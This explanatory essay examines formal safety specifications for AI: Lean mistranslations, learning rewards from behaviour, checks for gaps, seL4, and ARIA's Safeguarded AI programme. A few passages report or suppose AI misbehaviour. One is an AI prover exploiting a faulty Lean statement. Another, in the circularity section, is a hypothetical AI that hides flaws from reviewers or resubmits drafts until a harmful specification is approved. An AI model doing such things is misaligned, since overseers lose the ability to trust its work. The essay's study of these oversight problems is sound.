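*miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) found that the English and Lean versions differed for more than half of the problems. Some Lean versions left out part of the problem or added a helpful assumption, and 16 were impossible to prove as written. The researchers corrected more than 300 Lean statements. They also had AI systems translate the original English problems into Lean and then prove them. Lean accepted proofs from the best pair of systems for 77.5% of the test problems, but the score fell to 49.2% when the researchers gave no credit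 for heavily simplified translations.

*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of 7,559 Lean statements, many of them about unsolved problems, whose contributors have corrected 291 mistranslations. It sorts the mistakes by where they come from:

- The original is clear, and the translator got it wrong.
- The original is right but leaves out something that readers take for granted.
- The original doesn't express what its author meant.

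A better translator helps with mistakes in translation and perhaps with unstated conventions. But it will also reproduce errors in the original, as in the case of the warehouse owner who never mentioned fire exits.

Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, sometimes ambiguously. In November 2025 an AI system called Aristotle proved one that had been open for about 30 years. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website of Erdős's problems, pointed out in a forum discussion (Zulip Chat Archive, *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, 2025) that Erdős had asked two versions and Aristotle had solved the easier one. Terence Tao, quoted in Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, said that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis, and that without it the problem followed from a known result. The Lean statement also contained an unintended extra assumption, but Aristotle's proof didn't use it.

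In other cases, the translation was wrong. The mathematician John Carlos Baez reports that Aristotle found a trivial proof of another Erdős problem by exploiting an error in the Lean version. A paper quoted in Zulip Chat Archive (2025) describes the existing Lean statement of yet another Erdős problem as "incorrect for a subtle reason".

A single ambiguous word can make it unclear whether a problem has been solved. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom looked at an earlier project in which an AI system settled nine Lean statements drawn from seven Erdős problems. They count only four of the seven problems as unambiguously resolved. One of the others uses the word "density", which has at least three possible meanings in that problem. The system disproved the claim under one meaning and proved it under another, and the claim is still open under a third.

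Verified software has the same trouble with weak specifications. A mathematician who proves the wrong theorem can still prove the right one, but a robot may already be working in a warehouse when someone notices that its specification is wrong.

### Learning the specification from data

The owner may not need to state the rule about exits if the workers already follow it, because a system could watch them and work out what they care about. Inverse reinforcement learning does this by searching for a reward function that explains people's behaviour.

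Behaviour alone never determines the reward. A reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour, because every choice is then equally good. Somebody who perfectly maximises a reward *R* also acts exactly like somebody who perfectly minimises −*R*. To tell these explanations apart, the system has to assume something about how rationally people act, and it can't learn that from their behaviour alone.

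More data helps only with situations like those in the data. Suppose all the fire exits are on the north wall, and the workers never leave pallets there. Their behaviour fits "keep the exits clear" and "keep the north wall clear" equally well, and the difference matters only when the owner adds an exit on the south wall. If ten kinds of emergency never occur in the data, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to decide which of them require a clear exit, and all 1,024 fit the data perfectly. A learning algorithm will choose one, usually a simple one, but the data can't confirm that it chose correctly.

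In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and two colleagues proposed a different approach, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. A person and a robot play a game in which both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. The robot starts with a probability for each possible reward function and updates these probabilities as it watches the person. This setup gives the person a reason to teach the robot about the reward and the robot a reason to ask about it.

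Suppose that parking in front of an exit would save the robot time worth 10 points. With probability *p* the owner minds, and then parking there does damage worth 100 points. Asking the owner costs 1 point. On average,

- parking without asking is worth 10 − 100*p*;
- asking first is worth 10(1 − *p*) − 1, because the robot then parks only if the owner doesn't mind.

So the robot should go ahead if *p* is below 1/90 (about 1.1%), park somewhere else if *p* is above 90%, and ask if *p* is in between. A robot with a single fixed reward function would never ask, and neither would this one if its designers had left exits out of every reward function it considers, because *p* would be zero. The designers still have to think of exits, or use a set of reward functions broad enough to include them by accident.

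A verifier can allow for uncertainty in a similar way, by checking each plan against several candidate specifications. If their pass sets are *P*₁, *P*₂, …, *P*ₖ and a plan has to satisfy every candidate, the plans that get through are those in

*P*₁ ∩ *P*₂ ∩ … ∩ *P*ₖ

This set lies inside the acceptable set *A* if at least one of the candidates is sufficient, even if nobody knows which one. But the set may contain few plans or none.

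The verifier could instead accept any plan that satisfies candidates with a combined probability of 95%. More plans would pass, but if the only sufficient candidate has a probability of 4%, a plan can violate it and still be accepted. Candidates that all come from the same data or language model may also share a gap.

### Do language models already understand harm?

If you ask a current language model what could go wrong when a delivery robot stands still, it will very probably mention blocked fire exits. This weakens the old worry that an AI would take its instructions literally because it didn't know what people meant. Perhaps, then, the specification could simply be "do nothing that people would consider harmful", with a language model deciding which plans meet it.

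Developers already do something similar in training. Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic, uses principles written in ordinary language to shape a model's behaviour. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* notes that such principles may conflict, and that there is no way to prove the model complies with any of them.

A model's judgement could still be much better than a short list that people wrote. But a guarantee has to cover the plans that the system will choose. Even if the model recognises all of 3,000 randomly selected harmful plans, it may miss nearly 1 in 1,000 harmful plans overall. A planner that considers a million harmful plans could then find almost 1,000 that the model misses, and it will choose one of them if that plan scores highest.

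The figures of Ospanov and colleagues show something like this happening, although the concept is "means the same as" and not "is harmful". Researchers often grade translations into Lean automatically. A language model translates the Lean statement back into English, and a model then judges whether the result means the same as the original problem. On the original miniF2F test problems, a translator called Herald did as follows:

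| Attempts per problem | Correct according to the AI judge | Correct according to people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.6% | 55.3% |
| 128 | 97.5% | 62.7% |

When Herald made one attempt at a translation, the judge was a little stricter than people. With 128 attempts, the judge's approval rate nearly doubled, while people's rose by only about 7 percentage points. This happened without any deliberate deception by Herald. If a judge wrongly approves 2% of bad translations, and its mistakes are independent, it has about a 92% chance of approving at least one of 128 bad translations. Kimina, a better translator, left less room for wrong approvals. With 128 attempts, the judge approved 98.4% of Kimina's translations and people approved 90.6%.

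Nobody can prove that the model recognises every harmful plan, because a proof would need the formal definition of harm that the model was meant to replace.

### Looking for gaps in a written specification

People can examine a written specification more directly than a model's judgement. Suppose the owner requires that the gap between robot and worker, minus the robot's stopping distance, is at least zero. If an engineer writes this in Lean using natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) for distances in centimetres, subtraction stops at zero, so 50 − 200 gives 0. The requirement then holds whatever the robot does, even if it drives into a crowd at full speed. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026), which sets out criteria for judging formal versions of word problems, mentions this kind of subtraction as something to look for.

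A vacuity check can find this mistake. It replaces part of the formula with an absurd value and tests whether the proof still works. Here, the requirement still holds if the owner replaces the gap with 0, so the gap has no effect on it. Another version checks whether somebody comes near the robot in at least one run of the world model. If nobody does, the proof that the robot never touches anybody holds trivially. Vacuity checks don't catch requirements that have some effect but are too weak.

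Another method is to break the system on purpose. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the filter for duplicate requests in IronFleet, and the altered program still passed verification. Software can automatically make thousands of such changes, known as mutations. If one of them makes the warehouse robot stop for five minutes at random places and the robot still passes, the owner learns that the specification doesn't restrict where the robot stands. But many mutations that pass will be harmless, so somebody has to recognise that this one isn't.

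An AI system can also look for counterexamples, such as plans that the specification permits but people would reject. The nearest equivalent in mathematics is to try to prove and disprove a statement before anyone relies on it. Provers regularly try this on the statements in *Formal Conjectures*, and a proof or disproof usually exposes a mistake in the statement. The statement may claim too much if it is disproved, or too little if the proof is suspiciously easy. Contributors also write small test theorems for each new definition to check that it behaves as expected in simple cases.

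Comparing two drafts of a specification can reveal more than examining one alone. Suppose one draft has a distance rule that forbids a robot to stand within two metres of an exit, while the other has a path rule that requires a clear path, one metre wide, from every workplace to an exit. A solver can search for situations that one rule allows and the other forbids. It might find a case where the robot has stopped in a narrow aisle ten metres from the nearest exit, which only the path rule forbids. The owner can see that the path rule is right about this case without reading any logic. But the comparison won't reveal a danger that neither rule covers, such as a battery that gives off toxic fumes.

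Translating the formula back into plain language, as the tool *claimcheck* does, catches many differences between the request and the formula, but it can also hide some. A language model may well translate the faulty subtraction as "the gap must be at least as large as the stopping distance", which is what the owner meant.

*Formal Conjectures* combines several of these methods, and people who know both Lean and the mathematics review every submission. A later audit of 100 statements found at least 14 that didn't match their sources. Seven had changed slightly in meaning without getting easier, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than they should have been. Of these errors, the weak statements would be the most dangerous in a safety specification.

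### Is the argument circular?

If people need an AI system to tell them what harm is, or to specify it correctly, they seem to be relying on a system that already understands what they want and is willing to help. If they could trust a system that far, they would have much less need for a proof.

The usual reply is that people don't have to trust the source of a proposal if they can check the proposal itself. This already works for proofs. Adamczewski and Bloom tested AI systems on 68 open conjectures, using a checking program designed to withstand cheating. The program compares the theorem the AI proved with a trusted copy, rejects any extra assumptions and rechecks the whole proof from scratch. GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the conjectures in the main test, and people could accept the results without trusting the model.

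But somebody has to supply the trusted copy. Software drafted 18 of the 68 statements, and Bloom read each one to check that it matched the original problem. When Aristotle's proof came out, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard likewise first asked for somebody who knew Erdős's problems to confirm the statement. AI systems are getting better at drafting. A contributor in Zulip Chat Archive (2026) describes people who use AI to write Lean statements and then successfully feed it corrections from reviewers, who still have to know what the statement should be.

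It also helps to settle the specification before anybody has a solution. In July 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra, and said Claude Fable 5 had discovered it. The collection that *Formal Conjectures* describes already included the conjecture's Lean statement, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to fit the counterexample. But an AI that drafts its own safety specification can write one that suits the plan it already has.

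Long drafts are hard for people to review. If an AI system writes 5,000 clauses and a reviewer spends ten minutes on each, the review takes 833 hours, or about five months of full-time work. If the draft contains 50 dangerous flaws and the reviewer has a 95% chance of catching each one, the chance of catching all 50 is only about 8%. That estimate applies to honest mistakes. A system trying to get a harmful draft approved could put the flaws where reviewers are least likely to notice them, or keep submitting new drafts until one got through, much as Herald's 128 attempts got past the judge.

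Omissions in a specification are harder to catch than errors, because even a careful reading of every clause won't reveal a missing one. An untrusted AI can help as a critic. If it produces a plan that meets the specification but blocks a fire exit, the owner can see the problem by inspecting the plan. If it finds nothing, the owner learns less, because the AI may have missed a gap or hidden one.

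The owner can test the critic by deleting clauses on purpose and counting how many of these gaps it finds. Using two critics also gives a rough estimate of how many gaps both have missed. Suppose critic A finds 20 gaps, critic B finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. B found half of the gaps that A found. If B is equally good at finding the rest, its 15 gaps are about half of the total, so there are about 30. Together the critics have found 25, so about five remain. But two language models trained on similar text will tend to overlook the same gaps, so the number remaining is probably higher.

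Using AI to help specify what we want from AI is mostly not circular when people can check its drafts and criticisms for themselves. The charge of circularity is much stronger if the finished specification uses a language model to recognise harm, because the guarantee then depends on that model's judgement for as long as the system runs.

People must also be able to recognise a bad plan when they see one. Anybody can tell that a robot is blocking a door. But if a critic shows a biosafety board a DNA sequence that the specification permits, the board may not know whether it is dangerous, and may have to ask another AI.

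## What is gained by writing the specification down?

Advocates of guaranteed safe AI can accept that verification moves the difficulty into the specification and still call this progress. Ammann argues that most approaches to AI safety have to deal with the gap between what people intend and what they specify. An engineer who tests a robot has to decide which runs count as failures, and a company that trains a model on people's ratings relies on whatever the raters think is good. Writing the specification down lets people read it and object to particular clauses, which they can't do with thousands of ratings.

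She contrasts this openness with Constitutional AI, whose principles anyone can read, though it isn't clear how they affect what the model does. If a developer adds "keep emergency routes clear" and trains the model again, the developer has to test it to find out whether its behaviour has changed. Few people can read a formal specification, but if the warehouse owner adds the same rule to one, the verifier will reject every plan that blocks an exit in the world model.

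Every approach needs some account of what people want, but not always in advance. A safety inspector who finds a warehouse robot parked in front of a fire exit can object without ever having defined "obstruction", while a proof checker applies only what somebody wrote beforehand. If the warehouse owner uses both, a written specification has a further use, because the inspector's objection can become a clause that other warehouses copy.

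### How long is seL4's specification?

A written specification is open to scrutiny only if people can get through it. The operating system core seL4 is a good test, because its developers published the sizes. In 2009 a team led by Gerwin Klein reported roughly these figures:

| Part of seL4 | Lines |
|---|---|
| Abstract specification | 4,900 |
| Program in C | 8,700 |
| Proof | 200,000 |

The specification is more than half as long as the program. The comparison is rough because the two are in different languages, but a one-page statement could not replace the program.

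The proof is about 40 times as long as the specification, but nobody has to read it because a small program checks it. At 100 lines an hour, a reviewer would need 49 hours to read the specification and 2,000 hours, or about a year of work, to read the proof. Writing the specification took about four months of one person's time, compared with about 20 person-years for the proof and the tools behind it.

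The specification is easier to understand than the program because it describes what each operation does but not how. For example, the program uses a definite method to choose which task to run next, but the 2009 specification let the system run any task that was ready, or none. This made the specification shorter, but a system that never ran any task would have satisfied this part of it.

Researchers later proved that the specification implies some security properties, such as that one program can't change another's data without permission. Users who care about that property no longer have to work it out from the specification's 4,900 lines. There is also some practical evidence that the specification covers what matters for security. Ammann notes in *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a British research programme, that verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by testers on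 real systems, including a manned helicopter.

Nobody has written a specification of harm in general, so we can't calculate the same ratio for it. But even a good ratio wouldn't mean the specification was quick to review. Suppose the specification and its world model came to a million lines, and the AI system had a trillion parameters. The specification would be a millionth of the size of the system, a far better ratio than seL4's, but a reviewer reading 100 lines an hour would need 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work.

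The world model belongs in the count because readers have to check it too. The developers of seL4 assumed that the hardware worked correctly, and in 2009 they also assumed this of the compiler, but engineers had designed and documented both, whereas a specification of harm relies on a description of people. The warehouse robot's rule and world model fit on a page only because they leave out most of the warehouse, including the fire exit.

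### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

Dalrymple and colleagues would like society to settle the acceptable risk by deliberation, which requires a way to state the result. One option is a societal risk curve, which limits how often per year accidents of each size may happen. Suppose one chemical plant kills one worker every year, and another has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an explosion that kills 1,000 people. The expected number of deaths is the same, but whoever draws the curve has to decide whether the second plant is as acceptable as the first. Many people would probably say it's worse.

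Ordinary language lets people put off such decisions. A law can require "reasonable" care and leave the courts to decide what that means. But an owner who writes "at most one collision per million deliveries" admits to accepting some collisions, and the workers can ask why the limit isn't one in ten million. They can also ask whether "person" in the rule includes a visitor or a driver waiting outside. This helps the workers, but it may make agreement harder, because people who all want a "safe" robot may want very different limits.

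Deliberation doesn't produce a number by itself either. Suppose five people, after a long discussion, would accept yearly risks of a serious injury of 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. The average is about 1 in 450, the middle value is 1 in 10,000, and the strictest is 1 in a million, so the rule for combining their views can change the limit by a factor of more than 2,000. The limit may also depend on whether the five people are customers or workers, since customers get their parcels sooner if the robot drives faster, but only workers can get hit.

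In 2025 the British programme was funding six teams, from fields such as economics, law and philosophy, to study how specifications can reflect what society values, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. Ammann wants methods that let groups deliberate about acceptable risks, and bargaining rules that combine their preferences even when some of those preferences are unknown. If this succeeds, she writes, specifications will be "defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection". That is a high standard for any process, and parliaments often fail to meet it.

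### What does the notation hide?

One kind of specification that Ammann mentions limits the probability of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing. We could write it as

P(*H* | π) − P(*H* | ∅) ≤ 10⁻⁶

where *H* is the harmful outcome, π is the AI's policy and ∅ means doing nothing. Anyone who knows the notation can see that the limit is one in a million, but most of the important choices are elsewhere:

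- The definition of *H* may be hundreds of lines away. It settles which injuries count and who can suffer them.
- The baseline ∅ looks harmless, but once people depend on the system, doing nothing can kill them, and then a deadly policy can pass.
- The formula doesn't show what period the limit covers. If it applies to each delivery and the robot makes 1,000 deliveries a day, it permits about one collision every 2.7 years.

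A lawyer or a union representative could argue about each of these choices if somebody pointed them out, but probably wouldn't find them in the formula.

Even experts may miss flaws in a written specification. In 2023 Ho Chit Siu, Kevin Leahy and Makai Mann asked 62 people, some of them familiar with formal methods, to judge whether sets of formal rules for a simulated game of capture the flag would keep a player safe and let it complete its task. On average they were right 45% of the time. They tended to approve the rules, so they did worse on flawed specifications than on sound ones, and those who knew formal methods were especially prone to overconfidence. This was one experiment with a toy game, and better presentation or training might help. But it counts against the idea that publishing a specification is enough to open it to public scrutiny.

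### What has the British programme built?

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body, has put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a programme that began in 2024 under Dalrymple and is due to end in late 2027. The programme set out to show that AI could do useful work in areas such as energy grids under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers.

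The plan has changed a good deal since then. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the programme had cancelled its machine learning work, budgeted at £18 million, because frontier models were improving so fast that he expected them to gain most of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA then dropped a planned second round of applications to physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, wrote in May 2026 that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

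According to its programme page, ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million by late 2026, on problems ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on Android devices. Engineers have long experience of writing specifications for secure software, so these projects may well succeed without making it much easier to specify harm in the world.

The work on shared languages for models and specifications has narrowed. It started with 22 theory projects, and ARIA listed seven of them as closed by August 2026. According to the blog post *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)*, all but a few teams had been separated from the main project and could work on whatever they liked, while a smaller group was due to write a 300-page "thesis" by September.

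CatColab, a tool for building formal models together, shows what joint editing might look like. It was made by the Topos Institute, whose British branch has one of the theory projects. Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.5* (2026) gives the example of an epidemic diagram in which susceptible people become infected and then recover. A user can reuse that diagram and add vaccination to it, and the software displays the equations it's simulating. An epidemiologist who distrusts the model can therefore check both the diagram and the equations. Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.6* (2026) describes the next version, which extends this way of joining models to every type of model the tool supports. But a diagram of how a disease spreads doesn't include a judgement about how many infections are acceptable.

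Ammann also describes a database that would check proofs whenever somebody changes a model or specification, though in May 2026 it was still a list of design aims. Ordinary software for tracking changes compares text, so it can miss a conflict between edits to different lines. Suppose the warehouse robot has new sensors that reach 2.5 metres. One engineer raises its speed from 1.5 to 1.7 metres per second, and another raises the assumed walking speed of the workers from 2 to 2.4. With either change alone, the robot and a worker can together cover 2.355 metres before the robot stops, which is within the sensors' range. With both changes, they can cover about 2.66 metres, and the proof fails. The proposed database would reject the combination and show which requirement it breaks.

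Even with good tools, people writing a specification still have to ask a lot of questions. One of ARIA's teams, which works on medicine supply chains, interviewed more than 80 people in the industry for its work on models and possible applications.

### Do certificates make people careless?

When a specification is written down and a system is proven to meet it, people may trust the certificate more than the specification deserves. This danger seems plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. Siu and his colleagues tested people who were reading specifications, not the effect of a certificate. To test that effect, researchers could give two groups the same robot, tell only one group that it came with a safety proof, and count how many dangers each group reported. The experiment would be cheap, and it's surprising that it isn't a standard part of this debate.

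The history of verified systems gives mixed evidence on whether proofs make people less careful. The designers of the programming language Euclid dropped a precaution because they expected programs to be verified, but the developers of seL4 still test it even though it has been verified. A flaw in the WPA2 Wi-Fi handshake survived for 12 years after researchers published a proof of the handshake's security, and the proof may have discouraged people from looking. But old flaws also turn up in unverified software, so this case is weak evidence.

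The people who wrote a proof usually know what it assumes, so the risk is probably greater for those who receive only the certificate. Ammann wants certificates to be usable across organisations, so that a regulator can accept a company's safety case or one team can build on another's verified component. She points out that the recipients need good reason to believe that the proof is about the system they are dealing with. They also need to know what the specification leaves out, and that information is easily lost as the certificate passes between organisations.

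Secrecy could make this worse. Ammann suggests that some organisations will want certificates that others can check without seeing sensitive information. This could work well if a company hides its program but publishes the specification. If it hides the specification too, the public learns that the system meets a specification but not what that specification requires.

A partial remedy is to list on the certificate some things the system may still do. For the delivery robot, the first entry could be "may stop in front of a fire exit", which a warehouse worker can understand without reading any logic.
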